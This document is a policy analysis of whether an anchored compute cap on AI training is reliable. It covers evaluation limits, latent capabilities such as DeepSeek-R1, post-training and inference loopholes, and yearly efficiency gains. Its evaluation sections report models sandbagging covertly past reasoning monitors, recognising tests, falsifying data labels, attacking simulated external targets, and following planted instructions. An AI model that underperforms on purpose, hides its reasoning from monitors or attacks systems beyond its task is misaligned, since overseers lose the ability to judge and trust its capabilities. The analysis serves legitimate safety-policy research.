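For the most dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of Astra. This test shows what the model will do when it does not refuse, but not what it could do if a determined developer trained it further on the dangerous task. A regulator could require such worst-case fine-tuning for any model whose training run is proposed as the reference. That would be expensive, and the fine-tuned copy would be dangerous to keep.

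### Tasks that run out before the model's ability does

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating their success rate to the time a human needs. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

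When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the curve crosses 50% at task lengths for which METR has little data, so the result depends on assumptions about the curve's shape. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. An error of 20% hardly matters for most purposes, but the lack of long tasks is a more serious problem for a cap. If a regulator considered a month of independent AI research the danger point, testers could never detect it with tasks that each take a day or two. They can write longer tasks, but METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled people to do them, which becomes slow and expensive when each attempt lasts weeks.

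A model's horizon in one field is also weak evidence of its horizon in another. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. A model that does poorly on laboratory tasks may therefore still be dangerous at hacking, so a regulator would need separate tasks for each kind of danger.

### Arguments from inability

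Developers still have to decide whether a model is below a threshold, and they usually rely on an argument from inability. If a model can't do a simpler task that draws on the same skills, it presumably can't do the dangerous one. A margin between the model's score and the threshold is supposed to allow for errors in the test.

OpenAI used this argument to conclude that Astra is below OpenAI's Critical level in biology, which involves helping experts develop new and highly dangerous threats. The company relied on four tests of whether the model can predict the results of laboratory experiments, three of which used unpublished data. The table gives Astra's better result where OpenAI tested two versions.

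| What the model had to predict | Astra's score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a virus shell assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter the cells of which mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

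The unpublished data is a strength, because Astra can't have memorised the answers. Four results on the same side of their thresholds are also more convincing than one. The thresholds themselves are weaker. OpenAI says they were difficult to set for three of the tests, where it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change them as it learns more.

The size of the margin means little without an estimate of how far improved elicitation could raise the score. On the first test, Astra's score would need to rise by about 14% to reach the threshold. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, although on a very different task.

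An older test that OpenAI is retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find those that bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the test was meant to hide this. Some interim versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test software. Astra scored zero, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time. Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the question more than its knowledge of proteins.

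Barnett and Thiergart also examine a forward-looking version of the argument, in which testers look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. If the gap between the two is smaller than expected, or if both appear at once, the warning comes too late. This problem affects an anchored cap less than a policy of testing while scaling, because test results are not used to approve a larger run under the cap. The cap still depends on the dangerous ability being absent from the reference model itself, and testers can infer that from a simpler task only if the assumed relation between the simpler task and the dangerous one holds.

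### Models that recognise a test

Models such as Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often this text mentions the possibility of a test. Apollo found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's share was 50.6%. These counts may be too low, because the possibility of a test can affect a model's answers without appearing in its written reasoning. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

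A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most when the test measures what the model tends to do. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo thinks such low rates give no substantial evidence about whether the model is well behaved, because Astra often mentioned being tested and the testing period was short.

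A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it otherwise would. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking tests where it appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside targets that had nothing to do with the task. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, so AISI could not say whether Astra would also attack real targets.

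Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, because the model may still do its best. Recognition is a problem if the model also has a reason to do badly.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce a new final turn for each, while another model simulated the computer system's responses. Mentions of a test fell to 9.6%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to pick the original session from each pair, it chose Astra's imitation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This approach seems to work fairly well for office programming, where OpenAI has thousands of real sessions to copy, but no comparable archive exists for attempts to build a weapon.

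### Models that underperform on purpose

A model sandbags if it conceals what it can do. According to Rodriguez, researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether testers can detect this. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, training two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of the models odd habits to confuse the testers. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

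In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect their internals. It classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three honest models and one sandbagger, so the only model it cleared was hiding its ability. In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also train the models. It then classified two out of five correctly, which is still slightly worse than chance.

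Looking inside a model is often suggested as a way around deceptive answers. The blue team used probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that use the numbers inside a running model to predict whether it is being deceptive. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests and worked better than reading the models' answers. But they also raised false alarms on honest models with habits such as using double negatives, and the blue team could not tell when to trust them. After the game, the researchers tried other ways of inspecting the models' internals. Some looked promising, but the researchers already knew the answers by then, and they found no strong evidence that these methods would have won the game.

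Training worked much better. When the blue team trained each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, the model's full performance returned. The blue team still couldn't be sure which models had been sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved the honest ones. This hardly matters for a cap, because the regulator only needs to know what the model can do.

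The method needs a correct example, which testers have for known software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have none for abilities beyond those of human experts or for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. They made all their final models from one base model, and they say that ten models across a trial game and a final game are too few to estimate a detection rate.

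OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is getting harder to detect. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what they were doing. Both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can sandbag covertly but doesn't measure how often it would do so unprompted. Still, reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's real ability.

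### Dangers that nobody thought to test

If no test for a capability exists, the detection rate is zero, and by Bayes' rule a clean evaluation leaves the probability that the model has the capability unchanged. Barnett and Thiergart expect such gaps in testing because models learn from different material than people do. For example, a language model also trained on genomes might identify biological threats that human experts overlook.

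The tests of 2026 were often built after the events they were meant to warn about. OpenAI built its test of whether models attack the surrounding systems only after the Hugging Face breach. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had considered contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of runs from that test. Another new test exposed models to a message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that none of these measurements covers contact between agents working for the same user, which its staff had already seen internally. AISI based its simulated hacking tests on attacks that models had made on real software projects.

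These tests concern behaviour, but tests of abilities have the same difficulty. Open-ended exploration by experts can help, because they can follow up anything surprising. Public use can also reveal dangers that nobody had named in advance, as long as they show up in ordinary use. A reference model should therefore have a clean record in public use as well as a negative test result.

### How test errors affect C*

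An anchored cap is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that the reference model has each of five catastrophic capabilities, and their tests detect each capability half the time when it is present. If all five results are negative, the chance that the model has any given capability is still about 5%. If the capabilities are independent, the chance that it has at least one of them is nearly one in four.

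If the testers missed an ability in the reference model, most later runs with the same compute and similar methods will probably produce it too, so spreading the risk over many runs does not help. A company that wrongly clears its own model can still withdraw it or add safeguards, but a regulator that wrongly clears a reference model has given every developer permission to build an equivalent.

A later test can lower C*, because one positive result outweighs any number of earlier negative ones. If testers found a catastrophic capability in Grok 4, the regulator would have to move down to a smaller model and run the new test on that one too. If the next candidate were Llama 3.1 405B, the cap would fall about thirteenfold. Supporters of the anchor can accept this, since their rule follows the evidence. But the correction may come after other developers have trained models at the old level and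 published some of them. The rule would also have to specify who may order new tests and how soon a lower cap takes effect.

Supporters of the anchor could reduce the risk of such errors by accepting only reference models that have been through worst-case fine-tuning. On the evidence described here, the best candidate would be gpt-oss-120b. MIRI estimates that its training used about a hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

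## Capabilities that appear after a model was judged safe

Even worst-case fine-tuning can use only the methods that exist when the test is run. A latent capability is an ability that people can bring out of a trained model with methods nobody applied when they judged it. A sound test can miss such an ability because the method that reveals it was developed later. This differs from a testing error, such as a poorly written prompt, which better testers could have avoided at the time.

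GPT-3 is a fairly clear example of a model that gained a capability after its release. OpenAI released it in 2020, and in 2021 researchers trained it to look things up with a web browser. This training took about 0.01% of the compute of the original training and made the model's long answers more accurate. A tester in 2020 would have had little reason to try this training.

### How much later methods have added

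Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such methods using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with C FLOP gets a certain score, and that a new method raises the score. If a developer would need C′ FLOP of training to reach the higher score without the method, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

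A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: the prompt shows worked examples, so the model reasons step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
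| LATS: agent software that lets a model try, test and revise its solutions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| Verification: a trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on human preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5. For instance, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on the programming test than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, although GPT-4 was trained with roughly ten times as much compute.

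These figures are rough, and they describe the methods of 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's results, and many of the figures are lower bounds. The gains are also narrow. For example, Toolformer was no better at translation even though one of its tools was a translator. Chain of thought gave smaller gains on some newer models. But a dangerous ability can be narrow too, and several of the methods work better on larger models, which makes a cap set at the largest run riskier. The unit also can't be used when the plain model can't do the task at all, because C′ then has no sensible value.

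The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Part of that difference probably comes from developers putting more effort into reasoning models, so it overstates what reasoning training adds to a given base model.

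OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) describes pre-training as the stage that creates latent capabilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out. It also gives figures for how well OpenAI's base models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that these figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Mint's *Explained* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without improving this measure of text prediction.

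If Mowshowitz is right, a base model about as strong as the one behind GPT-4, the candidate with the best safety record, could support many of GPT-5.2's abilities. The inference is shaky, though. Mowshowitz says a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have caused a distortion, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Two base models with similar average predictions may also contain rather different knowledge.

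### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained using only reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

For each question in maths, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them, by comparing a final number with the known result or by running the code. It also rewarded answers in the required format. The training software then gave every answer a value,

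A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and four of the 16 are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusted the parameters to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason. During training it began to write longer answers, check its earlier steps and try alternatives.

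If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore mainly strengthens abilities the base model already shows occasionally. Much of the mathematical ability was present before this training, but it was unreliable. The base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. If every problem had that chance of success, 16 attempts at one would include at least one right answer 93% of the time.

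The published settings allow a rough estimate of the compute. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each. An answer could have at most 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, so the whole run used at most 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 × N operations and learning from it another 6 × N, where N is DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters:

8 × (37 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

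That is about 2% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The formula leaves out the compute needed to relate distant parts of a long text, but few answers can have been near the maximum length. If answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pre-training.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included the model's own successful answers, and then applied 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. If the last stage kept the earlier batch size and length limit, it used less than 10^22 FLOP.

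The table combines scores from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* with the scores for each stage from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 15.6% (base model) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 75.9% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
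| MMLU, mostly knowledge | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The gain was largest in mathematics and small on MMLU, where knowledge matters more than reasoning. The finished chat version of V3 would probably have scored above 15.6% on the AIME, so the comparison probably overstates the gain there. It probably understates the gain on the other three tests, because DeepSeek had already transferred some reasoning ability from an R1 model to the chat version. R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer.

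A regulator who tested V3 in December 2024 and found it too weak at difficult reasoning would have been right about V3 as released. Within weeks, that finding would no longer have shown what people could do with V3's parameters. Testing only the final R1 would also have missed some capability in graduate-level science, where R1-Zero did better, and DeepSeek published R1-Zero's parameters too.

None of these tests measures a catastrophic capability. But Guo and colleagues warn that if someone gets around R1's refusals, its stronger reasoning makes the dangerous plans it produces more feasible, and that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safety training. They also note that R1 could not yet use search engines or calculators, a limitation they expected to fix in the next version because the training would not be hard to set up.

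Whether this was a latent capability or a testing error depends on who was judging V3. DeepSeek could have predicted the result, because OpenAI had released a reasoning model three months earlier and DeepSeek had its own before V3 was finished. An outside tester would have known that models could be trained to reason, but not how well that training would work on V3.

OpenAI seems to have followed a similar path. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI made its reasoning models by further training its existing base models, through a complicated set of modifications that it keeps secret. When models are related in this way, an outside regulator could not easily tell which later ones descend from the one it had approved.

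### Models that already exist

A training cap forbids larger future runs but leaves the reference model in place. When a new method for increasing capabilities appears, people can apply it to that model without any further pre-training. The developer of a closed model can at least decide who may do this, but nobody can control who modifies an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Supporters of an anchored cap argue that another run of the same size adds little risk. This argument is strongest when the reference model is open-weight, but an open-weight release can't be undone if the model was wrongly judged safe.

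### What 10^23 FLOP of post-training buys

MIRI proposes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which would also cover models that predate its treaty. It concedes that post-training compute has a much less certain effect on performance than pre-training compute does.

The limit would have allowed DeepSeek to make R1-Zero. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the run would have used about 60% of the allowed compute, not counting the compute for attention between distant parts of the text. If answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the allowed compute would cover nearly eight such runs.

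A limit of 10^23 FLOP is tighter for a model with more active parameters. Reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the limit would allow about 31 billion tokens, or 3.9 million answers of 8,000 tokens each. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers. A developer could therefore train Llama on almost three quarters as many, which might be enough for a large part of R1-Zero's gain. The limit would be a serious obstacle to the heavy post-training that leading companies now do, since it is only 0.02% of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

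A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at the rate MIRI assumes, and would cost about $100,000 on MIRI's figures. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would forbid a repeat of R1-Zero, at least if the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, but the same chips could exceed it in about a week. Memory is a more practical obstacle for a small group. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, which is enough to hold V3's parameters at one byte each but probably not enough for ordinary training of the full model. Someone evading the limit could choose a smaller model or train only a small set of added parameters.

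MIRI's freeze on algorithms would help against new methods in runs that inspectors can see, but it would not stop anyone from applying R1-Zero's published method to an old model that had never been trained with it.

The rule would also have to add up the compute used in successive modifications. If ten firms each used 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the model the previous firm had published, the last model would have received 9 × 10^23 FLOP without any firm breaking a limit that applied to each run separately. A cumulative limit needs a record of every model's ancestry, which is difficult to keep once people can copy and modify the parameters freely.

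A regulator must decide whether to count the compute that models use to write text for their own training. In R1-Zero's training, writing the answers took about a quarter of the operations, but the share can be far larger. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and fine-tunes it on only the best one, about 97% of the compute goes into writing. If the rule treated this writing as ordinary inference, the developer could do most of the computation outside the limit.

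Copying another model's reasoning takes even less compute. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, and they then reasoned better than their original versions. A developer who can get enough text from an existing reasoning model can skip much of the trial and error.

### Counting every stage together

A single limit on pre-training and post-training combined would prevent developers from shifting compute from one to the other. If C* were set at the reference model's total compute, any further training of that model would exceed the cap and be unlawful.

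A smaller base model, however, could leave much of a combined cap for reinforcement learning. Suppose the cap were 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer could take DeepSeek-V3's base model, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and use about 3.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, more than 500 times the upper estimate for R1-Zero. Llama's safety record would be poor evidence about the result, because Meta used its compute very differently. A combined cap therefore needs a separate post-training limit to keep new models close to those already observed.

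### More compute at inference

Neither limit applies to someone who keeps the parameters fixed and has the model reason for longer, try more solutions or run as many copies at once. DeepSeek-V3 or R1 needs about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer, at 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. With 10^22 FLOP, a user could generate more than 13 million such answers. A company with millions of customers could not afford that much compute for each of them, but an attacker may need only one answer that works.

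From OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Scaling up the upper estimate for R1-Zero by that factor gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's estimated total training compute. The ratio comes from one company's models and may not hold for others. But if it is even roughly right, a strict limit on post-training still lets developers get the same gain from more inference, which takes a smaller increase in compute.

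Extra inference helps most when someone can recognise a good answer. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked, so extra inference and reinforcement learning both work well for hacking. Nobody can automatically check thousands of plans for a biological weapon, because testing them requires a laboratory. The safety judgement behind a cap is therefore likely to underestimate latent capabilities more in cybersecurity and parts of AI research than in biology.

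Governments could limit inference through the chips instead. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would distinguish running existing models from training new ones, and a sixteen-chip limit outside approved facilities would reduce how much inference a violator could run in secret. Approved facilities could still run existing models at large scale. Aguirre's proposed limit on a system's speed does cover inference, but it is far above the speed that any of the examples here require.

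### Whether the gains level off

Supporters of a cap can argue that a base model contains a limited amount of capability for later methods to draw out, and that these methods will soon exhaust it. R1's development gives this some support. After the earlier stages had trained its reasoning, the final round of training raised its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Ord's ratio also suggests that reinforcement learning soon needs a lot of compute to improve a model further.

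Other evidence suggests that further gains take increasing amounts of compute rather than hitting a ceiling. OpenAI used ten times more compute in reinforcement learning for its reasoning model o3 than before and found that performance kept improving. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. If a developer gains ten points by going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, gaining the next ten requires an additional 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

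Epoch AI expected reasoning models to improve more slowly once the compute for reasoning training caught up with the largest training budgets. A shortage of compute would cause that slowdown, so it would be little evidence of whether the base model still had untapped capability. Under such a trend, a firm limit on post-training restrains what people can get from known methods. This is a better argument for MIRI's limit than the claim that models run out of latent capability.

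A plateau can also come from the training set-up. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, R1-Zero's performance jumped. Someone who had stopped training just before then could have wrongly concluded that the base model had reached its limit. A plateau with one method does not rule out a large gain from the next method.

### Testing again and leaving a margin

Regulators could repeat their tests whenever a significant new method appeared, but if an open-weight model failed, its released parameters could not be recalled. A regulator relying on OpenAI's 2025 worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b should repeat the experiment with the best methods of 2026, and would have to keep funding such tests as long as the cap remained in force.

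Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower capability level than the one known to be dangerous. An anchored cap could include a buffer by dividing the reference run's compute by the gain expected from later methods. If the reference is Llama 3.1 405B and the gain is 5 to 20, the cap would be between 1.9 × 10^24 and 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower figure is about twice MIRI's limit.

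The right divisor is very uncertain because the gains differ from task to task, and Davidson and colleagues don't know how large the gains are when several methods are combined or how they change with scale. The buffer would apply only to new models, so anyone with enough chips could still use the new methods on Llama 3.1 405B.

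## Why equal training compute does not mean equal capability

Premise 4 of the argument for an anchored cap is that what held for the observed models also holds for other runs of the same size, now and later. A cap at C* limits the number of operations, but the developer still chooses the data, design and training methods. If those choices can produce a much more capable model with the same compute, the reference model's safety record is poor evidence that the next run will be safe.

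### Differences between runs of the same date

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both scored between 45 and 50 on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis compiles, yet Anthropic seems to have used about a tenth of xAI's compute. Methods across the field can't have improved tenfold in a week. The gap must come from how the two companies trained their models, or from errors in the compute estimates, since Anthropic has not published a figure.

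Data and design account for part of such gaps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on small language models and collected others' estimates. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from several such choices.

| Choice | Compute-equivalent gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better web text | Up to 3 between most older datasets; 10 claimed for one newer dataset | Comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP |
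| Better way of cutting text into tokens | 1.7 | Published estimate, highly uncertain |
| Mixture-of-experts design | 2 | Published estimates |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Calculation from scaling laws |
| Reasoning model instead of a conventional one | 10 | Published estimate; inference costs more |

The fourth row follows from the formula C = 6 × N × D. Two developers can use the same compute (C) with quite different numbers of parameters (N) and tokens (D), and influential advice from 2020 led people to use too many parameters and too few tokens. The gains from separate changes can't simply be multiplied to get the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, the total gain was 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

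How a developer divides compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning matters too. The essay *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* compares the most a model can learn from one example of each kind. Suppose that the right answer is a single token and that the model would give it with probability p. In pre-training the model sees the right answer, which carries −log₂ p bits of information. In reinforcement learning it finds out only whether its own answer was right, which carries at most

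−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If p is 0.001, pre-training yields about 10 bits and reinforcement learning about 0.01. If p is 0.5, both yield one bit. In practice a model may also write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gets that one signal. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches a weak model very little per operation and a better one much more. Bits are not all equally useful, of course, and one that helps a model prove theorems may be worth thousands that help it predict the next word. Still, two runs with the same total can end up far apart depending on when the developer switches from one kind of training to the other.

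Developers don't always find the best way to divide their compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. For GPT-5, OpenAI applied heavy post-training to a model smaller than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not scale this approach up to GPT-4.5's total compute because competition left too little time for the experiments and data collection. A cap would ease that time pressure, since a developer not allowed to exceed C* would have years to find the best use of it.

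### Stronger teachers and narrower subjects

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to transfer reasoning ability into DeepSeek-V3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but did not release it, and instead used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. If this is right, the compute used in Sonnet's own training run greatly understates the compute that went into the model.

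The teacher can generate training text with little compute. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters needs about 2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, around 2% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Even a rule that counted this compute would therefore barely limit the practice.

Distillation matters most if the reference run is well behind the frontier. A regulator might choose Llama 3.1 405B as the reference because its safety record is better than that of larger models. Meta could not distill from the models of late 2026 when it trained Llama, but a developer training at the same scale today can. If C* is set at the size of the largest run, a new model trained at the cap can't have a teacher that used much more compute.

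A developer can also use all the compute allowed under a cap to train a model on one subject. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences may be better at predicting how a mutation changes a virus than a general model trained with many times as much compute, because the general model also has to learn law, cooking and programming. The October 2023 US executive order allowed for this by setting its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. An anchored cap is set at the compute used to train a general language model, and that model's safety record is no evidence about a biological model trained with the same compute.

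### The average run and the best run

Hooker objected to compute thresholds in 2024 on the grounds that equal training compute does not mean equal capability. MIRI cites her and others for the point that a smaller run with good data and algorithms is often more capable than a larger run without them. MIRI also cites her on the uncertain effects of compute used in post-training and at inference.

The usual reply is that compute tracks capability well enough on average. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, argues that developers buy huge amounts of compute because doing so has reliably produced more capable models. MIRI considers the correlation reasonably good, especially if a treaty also restricts research into algorithms.

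Over the range from GPT-3 to Grok 4, average capability would rise clearly with training compute even if runs of equal size differed tenfold in how efficiently they used it. Compute is therefore a good enough guide for deciding which developers to inspect. A cap, however, also permits the most efficient runs. Suppose that 30 developers each train a model at C*, and that their efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. The best of the 30 would typically be about two standard deviations above the average, which makes it about nine times as efficient as the average run. Unless the reference run was also exceptionally efficient, the cap would permit a model much more capable than the reference model.

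### Effective compute

Later runs differ even more from the reference run, because methods improve. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 40 and 45 on the Intelligence Index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from that September, scored about 66. Each took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, because DeepSeek developed both from the DeepSeek-V3 base model. Most of the difference in their scores came from later training. GPT-4 used more than five times as much compute as either model and scored 21.5.

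Effective compute expresses such improvements in the same unit as training compute:

E = C × g^t

C is a run's training compute, t is the number of years since a chosen date, and g is the factor by which better methods and data multiply the value of each operation each year.

The formula assumes that progress is steady and equal across all tasks and run sizes. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the formula is still useful for showing how quickly a fixed compute cap stops corresponding to the same level of capability.

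### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most widely used value, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They collected data on 230 models, including 103 transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and fitted a scaling law that allows the effect of parameters and data to change over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, and it may be too high because methods tended to improve at the same time as training compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total by a factor of ten, which would put g at little more than 2.

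In December 2025, Ho and other co-authors published a new estimate of about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. They used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of loss, so their figure includes gains from post-training. Their model is

S = k × log₁₀ C + b

where S is a model's score, k is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes, and then used it to work out b for other models. If k were 9 and b rose by 7 points a year, for example, g would be 10^(7/9), or about 6. The weak point is k, which rests on just twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series.

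Estimates are much higher when they measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the smallest training run that reaches a given score shrinks. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 covered models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score level on the Intelligence Index, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low compute. The median rate of decline was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was almost 60. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are consistent with these estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the compute, seven and a half months later, a rate equivalent to a factor of 40 a year.

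The catch-up figures are rough. Rates at individual score levels ran from 2 to about 30,000, and the accompanying judgement of the overall rate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and many of the efficient models probably learned from stronger ones.

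The last point determines which estimate fits which cap. Under a low cap such as MIRI's, much larger models remain in use and can help train new ones, so catch-up rates are relevant. Nobody can catch up with the world's largest model this way, so the estimate of 6, though uncertain, is the better guide for a cap at the frontier.

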